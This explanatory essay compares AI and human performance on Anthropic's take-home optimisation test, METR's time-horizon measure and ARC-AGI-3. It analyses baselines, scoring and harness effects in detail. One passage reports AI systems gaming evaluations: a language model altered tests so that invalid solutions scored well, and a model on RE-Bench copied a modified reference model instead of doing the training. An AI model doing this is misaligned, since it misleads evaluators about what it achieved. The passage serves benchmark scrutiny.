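Steering Claude may not improve its result within two hours. Hume thought that even before Opus 4, more than half of the candidates would have done better to delegate the whole test to Claude. With Opus 4.5, he worried that people would always still be working out what the model had done after it had moved on, and that the best strategy might be to sit back and watch.

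Still, a person can catch some of a model's mistakes. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, matthewtejo describes AI suggestions that might make sense on a real processor but didn't reduce the simulator's count. Someone who understands the test's scoring can quickly reject such suggestions.

To separate these effects, Anthropic would need scores from people without AI, from the model alone, and from people using that model, all within the same time limit. Anthropic has no reason to collect all three for a hiring test, which is meant to tell applicants apart and can't do so once everyone can submit the same AI solution. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) describes a manager who stopped using coding interviews for his team in October 2026 for a similar reason.

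### Has a model passed the best human since?

Newer models have gone far below 1,363 cycles. The investment firm Paradigm runs a public leaderboard for the test and lists some single runs by AI models for reference in Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*:

| Model | Time | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| GLM 5.2, repeated improvement | 48 hours | 1,404 |
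| GLM 5.2, one run | 3 hours | 1,990 |

Paradigm warns that these runs may not be reproducible. They were also allowed more than the two hours Opus 4.5 had in Anthropic's claim. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, nearly caught up with Opus 4.8 when it had 16 times as long, so a time limit can also determine which AI system does better.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Fable 5's 999 cycles beats the best human solution, because the company has never released the human score. For the human to still be ahead, "substantially better" than 1,363 would have to mean at least 27% fewer cycles, which is possible. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* reported within weeks of the test's release that totals below 1,000 could be reached. When Qu and colleagues reported a new record of 1,103, they had beaten Anthropic's published AI score of 1,363, not the unreleased human score. By then, sambhavg (2026) had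 already posted a 1,218-cycle solution in *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome*.

The leaderboard doesn't settle the question either. Paradigm counts 650 players and 11,757 runs, but players can use any AI they like, so a low score doesn't show that a person reached it unaided. Models trained after January 2026 may also have published solutions in their training data, which no candidate had access to in 2025.

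Low scores also need checking. On the first day after the public release, Anthropic received several solutions below 1,300 cycles, and all were invalid because a language model had altered the tests to make the problem easier. On RE-Bench, METR also saw a model that was supposed to speed up a training program skip the training and copy a modified version of the reference model instead. Paradigm now runs each submission on nine random inputs, counts the worst result, and rejects solutions that exploit the scoring software.

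### When a short limit is fair

A two-hour limit can be fair even though it suits AI. Someone who has to restore a crashed payment system before the shops open needs the best repair available by then, even if an engineer could find a better one with more time. Reading the code is part of that job, so an AI system that understands unfamiliar code in a minute has a real advantage. Subtracting the human's reading time would hide it.

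Competitions, including the mathematics contest in a later section, also have time limits that everyone accepts in advance. Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, reports that its agent won a four-hour programming contest against people in real time, using a method that outperformed the organisers' intended solution. An OpenAI agent had earlier come second in the world tournament of the same series. For these results, "beat the human contestants" needs no further explanation, because the contests are meant to compare what entrants achieve by the deadline.

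Code for AI chips is different because it may run for months. Suppose a program occupies machines that cost $100,000 a day. The improvement from 1,579 to 1,487 cycles, which took Opus 4.5 another nine and a half hours, would save almost $6,000 a day. A company would wait a week for the best engineer's version if it were substantially better still. Hume considered even four hours shorter than most real tasks in the job, and he chose two hours because applicants could fit that into a weekend.

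## Human hours as a unit of difficulty: METR's time horizon

Anthropic gave people and models the same two hours and compared their scores. METR's *time horizon*, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, instead uses human time to measure how hard a task is. METR times people on each task, then works out how hard a task an AI system can manage. The calculation doesn't include the time the AI takes.

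METR introduced the measure in a March 2025 paper (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al., 2025). The paper put the horizon of leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A year later, METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. The chart of these numbers has been unusually influential for a benchmark result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits the chart with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development.

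### Timing people and fitting a curve

These recent figures come from a version of the test with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Five of the longer ones come from RE-Bench.

METR pays people to do the tasks as fast as they can, typically with about four attempts per task. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the *n* successful times (the *n*th root of their product). If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, says that ordinary averages would make the task times about 25% longer.

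An AI agent then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a *logistic curve* to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and *b* are numbers that METR estimates separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

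$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/b}$$

For GPT-5, METR published a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported. At 80% the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1, or one quarter, so 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/b). That makes *b* about 0.81, and the whole curve follows:

| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
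| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

GPT-5's time horizon at 80% success is five and a half times shorter than at 50%. The formula gives a 99% horizon of 29 seconds, but that figure is too unreliable to use. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 very diverse tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on about a third, and gives mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 AI systems. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes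 or all fails, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Running the same model again on a task it has failed therefore helps less than it would if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

### What ten hours doesn't mean

A model with a ten-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for ten hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because the agents look fewer things up and often write the code in one go. METR doesn't publish exact times because they depend heavily on the provider and the set-up.

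The model can't necessarily do a professional's ten-hour day of work either. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while most jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and goals that no program can score. METR also wants tasks that don't split into independent pieces, whereas a working day is often made up of many small jobs. A thousand one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

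Time horizons also vary greatly by field. METR found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight, where models misread what was on the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that gap still held, a model with a ten-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 6 to 15 minutes on these visual tasks. Current models may well have narrowed the gap.

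A 50% success rate, the threshold METR uses for its time horizon, is high enough for some tasks but not others. In the GDPval calculation, it was enough to save time on a task because an expert could check the result in under two hours. Kwa points out that some work, where errors are damaging and hard to spot, isn't worth automating until the success rate reaches 98% or more.

### Contractors and maintainers

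METR's baseliners are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most of them went to one of the world's top 100 universities. They are much better qualified than the crowdworkers in the old language tests, but they start each task without prior context. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take in their own job. Kwa adds that top engineers, such as those at the AI companies, would be faster.

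METR had contractors do some tasks from its own internal code and compared their times with those of the code's maintainers. Ziegler and colleagues report that the maintainers, who had more context, were 5 to 18 times faster.

Suppose the maintainers' advantage were the same on every task in the suite. Every *t* would then shrink by the same factor, the AI's passes and fails would stay as they are, and the fitted *h* would shrink by that factor too:

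| Model and success rate | METR's baseliners | People 5 times faster | People 18 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 80% | 25 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| GPT-5, 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 50% | 12 hours | 2 hours 24 minutes | 40 minutes |

"Opus 4.6 can do a task that takes a day and a half" and "Opus 4.6 can do a task that takes 40 minutes" could describe the same performance, depending on whether the person timed is new to the project or knows it well. The developers in METR's productivity trial, who got no faster with early-2025 tools, knew their projects well because they had worked on them for years.

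Converting every horizon from contractors' time to maintainers' time by dividing by the same factor, such as 18, lowers the whole trend line without changing how often it doubles. A factor of 5 equals 2.3 doublings and a factor of 18 equals 4.2. At one doubling every seven months, the maintainers' line would therefore run 16 to 29 months behind the contractors', which matters to anyone using the chart to predict a date.

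The full factor is probably too harsh for this suite, though. Maintainers are fast because they know where everything is in their code base, and most of METR's tasks have no code base that anyone could already know. The table shows how the horizon would change for real work inside an established project, if the AI did as well there as on METR's tasks.

### Failed attempts and guessed times

Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose three people finish a task in 2, 2 and 4 hours, and a fourth gives up after 8. METR's method gives the geometric mean of the first three times, about 2.5 hours. But the task would have taken the fourth person more than 8 hours. Even counting that attempt as 8 hours would raise the mean by a third, to about 3.4 hours.

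Statisticians handle such cases with *survival analysis*, which treats an unfinished attempt as a lower limit on the time a task takes. Kwa agrees that this would raise METR's estimates of task length. METR decided against it because baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the failures included, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. So METR's choice makes the models look somewhat worse, but the effect is small compared with a factor of 5 or 18.

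Some tasks have no usable human time because nobody tried them or too few people succeeded, so a researcher or an outside expert estimates the time instead. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of tasks with estimated times at 29% of the suite.

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry found that about 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4. A task listed at eight hours from an estimate could easily be a two-hour task.

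Errors in measuring task length tend to inflate the time horizon rather than simply average out. Some tasks rank among the longest partly because somebody overestimated their length, so a model that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it completed. Barry's rough correction lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by about a third, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but he warns against relying on that number because the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

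Guesses are also more common among the long tasks. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with noticing that a consistent error on long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. Suppose the guesses for long tasks are double the true times and the times for short tasks are correct. A model series whose true horizon rose from two hours to eight would then appear to go from two to 16, which is three doublings instead of two. ErnestScribbler notes that stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks, a related bias that METR's public data can't rule out.

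### Human reliability

METR's procedure also works on people. Their time horizon is the task length at which the same curve, fitted to all the human attempts, both successful and failed, crosses 50%. Ziegler and colleagues got about 1.5 hours for their baseliners.

The human baseliners had a time horizon of an hour and a half, even though some of the tasks are listed as taking people eight hours. The eight-hour figure counts only the people who finished, and most attempts at long tasks failed. If the comparison is taken at face value, GPT-5 had passed the baseliners by August 2025, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon eight times theirs.

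METR thinks 1.5 hours is too low, and its reason for discarding failed attempts applies here too. A contractor who gets bored, hits a technical problem or decides the pay isn't worth more time counts as a failure, although they could have done the task. Even a modest number of such failures lowers the measured horizon a lot. Suppose 30% of attempts fail for such reasons at every task length. The measured success rate is then 70% of the true rate, so it falls to 50% at the length where the baseliners' true rate is still 71%. With a slope of 0.8, about the same as GPT-5's, a measured horizon of 1.5 hours would mean a true horizon of 4.7 hours. If 40% of attempts failed for such reasons, the true horizon would be about 11 hours.

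There is still a good argument hidden in that awkward number. METR holds AI systems to a fixed 50% or 80%, but people don't succeed 80% of the time on long tasks either. A fairer question might be up to what length the AI is more reliable than a person. Both curves are logistic, so the answer is the length at which they cross. If the human curve is half as steep as the AI's, which would happen if people sometimes fail easy tasks but hold up well on long ones, the algebra is simple:

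$$t_{\text{cross}} = \frac{h_{\text{AI}}^2}{h_{\text{human}}}$$

With a horizon of 2.3 hours for GPT-5 and 1.5 hours for the baseliners, the crossing length is 3.5 hours, longer than either horizon. Because the formula squares the AI's horizon, each doubling of that horizon quadruples the crossing length. On this view, AI is further ahead than it appears on METR's chart, and its lead is growing faster.

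If the human time horizon is instead 4.7 hours, the two curves cross at 1.1 hours, and GPT-5 would be less reliable than a baseliner on anything longer. The result also depends on the assumed slopes. If the two curves are equally steep, they never cross, and whoever has the longer horizon is more reliable at every task length. Paying baseliners more, and making them lose money if they gave up, could change both the human horizon and the slope. Human reliability is a better standard than a fixed success percentage, but METR collected its human data to learn how long tasks take, and the data can't support that comparison.

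### How precise the numbers are

People criticized the chart almost as soon as it became famous. Nguyen and Fithian cite several critiques, including Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR Graph* (January 2026), and say that many of them question whether the tasks resemble real work, whether human time means the same thing from one task to the next, and whether METR measured it well. The maintainers' times and the guessed times show that these are fair questions. METR concedes much of this. Kwa writes in the note that people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

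In *How to game the METR plot*, another critic, shash42 (2025), counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes noticeably change the estimated horizon. METR's own estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a wide 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half.

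Barry analysed the same data in many reasonable ways. The time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 varied the most, because the model was close to the limit of what the task suite could measure.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counts as solved | about 9 hours |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
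| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks and the noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, Barry changed the data so that the model did *better*, yet its 50% horizon fell by a quarter. The logistic curve predicts almost perfect success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has too few long tasks to constrain it. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls while the 80% horizon almost doubles to over two hours. A small rise in the 50% horizon can therefore mean that a model has become less reliable on easy tasks.

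The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 scored far above its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. His explanation is that five tasks can move a result this much.

All of these values lie inside the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, though by early March her January prediction that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year already seemed much too conservative to her. The exact horizon of one model is very uncertain, but no choice of method reduces the 12 hours to the 50 minutes of a year earlier.

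METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are all roughly equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look identical on the chart. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same curves.

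The approach also works only if the time a task takes humans predicts whether AI will fail at it. Human time predicts this well on METR's software tasks, but METR found only a weak link in tests of video understanding. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that also found a weak link across a broad range of ordinary work. A "time horizon for office work" might therefore mean very little, even if the human times were measured carefully.

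### Past sixteen hours

To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated only weeks after METR had enlarged it. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A published horizon of 20 or 40 hours on that suite therefore shows little more than that the model's horizon is long.

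Adding longer tasks is hard because METR would have to buy 160 hours of skilled work to time four people on a 40-hour task, and most of the attempts might fail. A comment on the LessWrong post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the related point that fewer people can do the tasks at all as they get longer.

METR published a new task suite on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The measure was first based on timing people, but the human times in the new suite are mostly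 estimates, so results for the best models now depend mainly on expert guesses about how long people would take. If these estimates are about as noisy as the old ones, a task listed at 40 hours might take a person anywhere from 10 to 160.

The new suite also includes open-ended tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The suite has too few such tasks to show yet how fast models are improving at this kind of work.

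In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published about tasks inside the two companies. He estimates real-world horizons, at 80% success, of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's models and 9 minutes for Google's. Extending METR's chart to the same models, using Epoch's general capability index, gives horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

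Some of this gap is expected, because the human times depend on who does the task. If the companies' figures reflect how long their own researchers would need, those researchers have the same kind of knowledge as the maintainers, and adjusting by a factor of 5 to 18 would leave only a two- to sevenfold gap at OpenAI. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. Suppose nobody could do 15% of the tasks that people hand over, for instance because a file is missing. To reach 80% overall, the model would have to succeed on 94% of the rest. On GPT-5's curve, that alone would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than five. Neither adjustment justifies reading a nine-hour horizon to mean that a company can hand over nine-hour jobs. Naam attacks that reading, and METR has also warned against it.

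*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* and the comments under it mention several possible replacements, including AI judges that estimate how long a task would take a person, cheaper ways to collect human times, and data from real use. Many of the new measures wouldn't be in human hours. Losing that unit might matter less than it seems to. When Nguyen and Fithian gave each model a plain ability score with no hours in it and rescaled the scores to fit METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical.

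Human hours made the chart easy to understand, and AI judges would be a way to keep them. METR would have to calibrate such judges on tasks that people have actually done, and most of those are short. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising with human time beyond 30 hours as it does below that. A judge that is accurate on four-hour tasks could be badly wrong about a month-long one, and checking its estimate would require someone to spend the month doing the task.

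## Counting actions instead of minutes: ARC-AGI-3

METR measures tasks by the time a person needs to complete them. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of small computer games, counts actions instead. Players get no instructions and have to work out each game's rules and goal by trial and error. An AI system's score depends on how many actions it takes to finish each level, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time.

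The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The leading models all scored below 1%, while ARC Prize set the human score at 100%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. Between March and September, ARC Prize changed the level of human performance that counts as 100%.

### How the games and the score work

ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, 25 of which anyone can play. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a prize competition. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels build on what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects and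 conventions such as green for "go", so general knowledge should help very little.

At launch, the score for a finished level was

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

with a maximum of 100%. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the ratio is one tenth and the score is 1%. An AI that takes 20 actions scores 25%. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise systems that try many moves blindly. An unfinished level scores zero. Level two counts twice as much as level one, level three counts three times as much, and so on, and the final score is the average over all the games.

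A low score can therefore come from taking more actions than the baseline or from failing to finish levels. An AI that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline on the first three levels of a six-level game and then gets stuck scores 29%. Real results combine both causes. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) cites an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 that finished 113 of 182 levels, or 62%, but scored only 36%.

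Under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, only moves in the game count as actions. Reasoning steps and tool calls don't count, and the formula has no term for computing or elapsed time, so an AI system could think for an hour before every move without losing a point. Counting actions is still a sensible way to measure how much experience a player needs with something new. The result doesn't depend on the computer's speed, and needing few actions matters outside games, where trying things out can be expensive or dangerous. But a score based on actions can't support a claim that an AI system is faster or cheaper than people.

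On the official leaderboard, ARC Prize stops an AI that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. In the example with a baseline of 10, the AI would have to stop at 50 actions, so it would score zero instead of the 1% it would earn by finishing in 100. ARC Prize calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished at five times the baseline would earn only 4%. The effect on that level's score is small, but the AI also loses the chance to play later levels, which carry more weight and which it might have played better.

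### From the second-best player to the median

About ten members of the public tried each game. At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions among them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that the baseline changed to the median on 14 April, less than a month after the launch. The median includes only players who finished the level, and if there is an even number of them, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%.

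ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes two main problems with using the second-best player as the baseline. Luck could dominate the score, because on at least one level an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to reach the minimum number of actions, however well the player did afterwards. One unusually efficient run could also set the standard for everyone else. The old maximum score caused a separate problem, because somebody who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%.

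To compare the two rules, suppose ten people try a level and five finish it. The second-best finisher needs 24 actions and the median finisher needs 36.

| Player | Actions | Score with the second-best baseline | Score with the median baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest person | 20 | 100% | 115% |
| Second | 24 | 100% | 115% |
| Third | 36 | 44% | 100% |
| Fourth | 50 | 23% | 52% |
| Fifth | 90 | 7% | 16% |
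| Five people who don't finish | – | 0% | 0% |
| AI system | 40 | 36% | 81% |

The AI does better than seven of the ten people, yet it scores 36% under the launch rule and 81% under the new rule. The ten people average 27% under the launch rule and 40% under the new one, although "human performance" is 100% under both.

ARC Prize reported a much smaller effect, an increase of 0.5 percentage points for both humans and AI, but did not explain how it calculated the average. The change makes no difference on levels that only two or three people finished, because the second-best player is also the median. In five of the 25 public games, this was true of the final level, which has the most weight.

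For models that scored below 1%, even half a point would be a large relative gain. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37% in The Decoder's launch article, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and 0.40% in the version of the paper dated 20 April. Between the same two sources, GPT-5.4 went from 0.26% to 0.20%, Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.25% to 0.50%, and Grok 4.20 from zero to 0.10%. An easier baseline can't lower a score, so the drop for GPT-5.4 must have another cause. The choice of baseline made little difference to the overall picture in spring 2026, when every model scored close to zero.

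The new maximum matters more for strong systems. According to *VISTA* (2026), the official scoring program caps the squared ratio at 1.15. An AI reaches that cap with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even half as many actions as the baseline earns nothing extra. Good levels can now also make up for a bad one. In a six-level game, a player could need twice the baseline number of actions on level three and still score 100% by reaching the maximum on all the others. ARC Prize is therefore not quite right that a score of 100% means matching the median on every level.

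### Humans at 100%

The 100% score reported for humans is on a different scale from the AI scores. It means that, for each game, at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished it. ARC Prize revised or dropped games that were too hard for its testers, so every game in the benchmark meets this standard by design.

An individual usually did much worse. ARC Prize published records of 342 plays of the public games, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of the 14 who tried another did. From these records, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the scale used to score the models.

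momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, made a rougher estimate of 40% to 80% and accused ARC Prize of designing its metric to guarantee high human scores. momom2 objects that the formula punishes below-human performance quadratically "for no reason", that the human baselines are noisy, and that the score can't measure superhuman performance. The last point is clearly right, given how soon the score reaches its maximum. The first seems unfair, since ARC Prize does give a reason for squaring the ratio and published the rule. But "humans 100%, AI below 1%" does invite readers to compare an individual AI run with the combined success of a group of people. The same comparison with an average of 48% would still have shown an enormous gap in March.

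Some testers who failed a game could probably have finished it. Testers received a fixed payment for a 90-minute session and five dollars for each game they finished, so they could earn more by abandoning a hard game and trying another. Successful attempts lasted a median of 8.1 minutes and unsuccessful ones 5.9. METR's contractors also gave up on tasks they might have finished if they'd had a better reason to continue.

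ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, had the same problem. It consists of static puzzles where the player infers a rule from examples. Its leaderboard lists a "human panel" at 100%, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that this means at least two people solved at least part of each puzzle within two attempts, not that any one person scored 100%. On the 120 puzzles used to test commercial models, an average of about 4.8 out of nine or ten people solved each puzzle, so the average person's success rate was 53% or lower.

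The two figures are easy to reconcile. Suppose ten people each have a 53% chance of solving a puzzle, independently of one another. The chance that at least two succeed is

$$1 - 0.47^{10} - 10 \times 0.53 \times 0.47^{9} \approx 99.4\%$$

so a group of people who each fail almost half the time would still pass nearly every puzzle by the panel's standard. The designers also removed puzzles that didn't meet it. This resembles best-of-n for people, and pooled human scores in mathematics, the subject of the next section, create the same difficulty.

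Other averages for ARC-AGI-2 are higher. The ARC website has given 60%, and the benchmark's technical paper gives 75%, apparently because its average includes many easier training puzzles. The 53% may also understate people's ability. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) counts any look at a puzzle lasting more than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who glanced at a puzzle and moved on counts as having failed.

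An AI system that scores 85% on ARC-AGI-2 thus scores well above the average tester but below the "human panel", which is a group rather than a single person.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's official leaderboard. OpenAI found this low score puzzling for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, and traced much of the shortfall to the harness. After each move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, which summarises earlier material when the record gets too long. With these changes, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

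ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* therefore reports two sets of results for the newer model. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives scores on the private games for commercial models at four of the six reasoning-effort settings. The cost per game is the total bill divided by 55, the number of games in that set.

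| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost per game | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |

In the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none", far above its best result in the first. More reasoning lowered the total cost of runs in both harnesses, perhaps because a model that understands a game sooner makes fewer moves.

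OpenAI used the 99.9% figure in its launch announcement. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, since they all get the same simple interface. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago and doesn't have to reconstruct it from notes after every move. The adapter also uses ordinary features that any developer can switch on, and it contains no instructions about how to play the games.

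ARC Prize had good reason to worry about harnesses that do contain such help, because a high score with a specialised harness can reflect the knowledge of the people who built it. Researchers at Duke University developed one such harness on a few public games. In ARC Prize's early tests, it raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of another game. On a different game, the model scored zero with and without it.

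A model's performance is harder to separate from that of its tools when it builds them itself. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. Astra wrote a separate set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. momom2 had guessed that the benchmark would become easy once models built such tools by default. That may be true, but Astra's 99.9% score didn't depend on them. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers couldn't run programs and didn't even have a scratch pad.

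### Fewer actions at a higher price

In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures are much more informative than the 98.6% score for the same setting, because the scoring formula gives no extra credit for such a large lead.

The human baseline is the median of the testers who finished, and many didn't. On the last level of the game that only two of 14 people completed, the baseline is the slower of those two, who still got further than the 12 others. The human scores on the harder levels therefore come from better players than the "median tested human" in ARC Prize's summary, so that description understates Astra's result.

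ARC Prize's human players are still not the best available. It recruited members of the public in San Francisco without regard to puzzle experience and paid them for finishing games, with no bonus for using few actions. Pressing a key to see what happens takes almost no effort, so some of them probably used more actions than they needed. A strong puzzle player with a financial reason to save moves would be harder to beat. Using half the median number of actions would often be enough to beat the second-best player too, but ARC Prize hasn't reported Astra's score against the original baseline.

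Human attempts were far cheaper, though. ARC Prize paid each tester $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. Astra's headline bills were about $17,000 to $26,000 for each run of 55 games, or $315 to $475 per game. The model therefore cost 25 to 37 times as much per game as a human attempt.

People often fail, however, so a finished game costs more than an attempt. If they finish 42% of the time, as on the public games, each finished game costs about $30 in session pay plus the $5 bonus, or $35. Astra's 99.9% run cost roughly ten times that. The private games are harder, so people presumably finish fewer of them, and the real difference may be smaller. If they finished a quarter, each finished game would cost $56, and Astra would be about six times as expensive.

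ARC Prize also gives a human cost that counts only the electricity needed to power a tester's brain, which is less than a tenth of a cent per game. But the price of using Astra covers much more than electricity, including OpenAI's computers and staff, so it should be compared with what someone has to pay a person to do the work.

The comparison with people does not include elapsed time. ARC Prize reports that the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster than the Standard runs on games that Astra finished in both harnesses, but it does not report how long Astra took per game. A successful person needed about eight minutes per game, and Astra may have been faster or slower.

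### What ARC Prize doesn't conclude

Astra's result on the private games supports a strong claim about quality, because it finished almost all of them and usually needed much less trial and error than the people who succeeded. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to still separate humans from AI even after AI could finish the games. It now says that once frontier models understand how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people.
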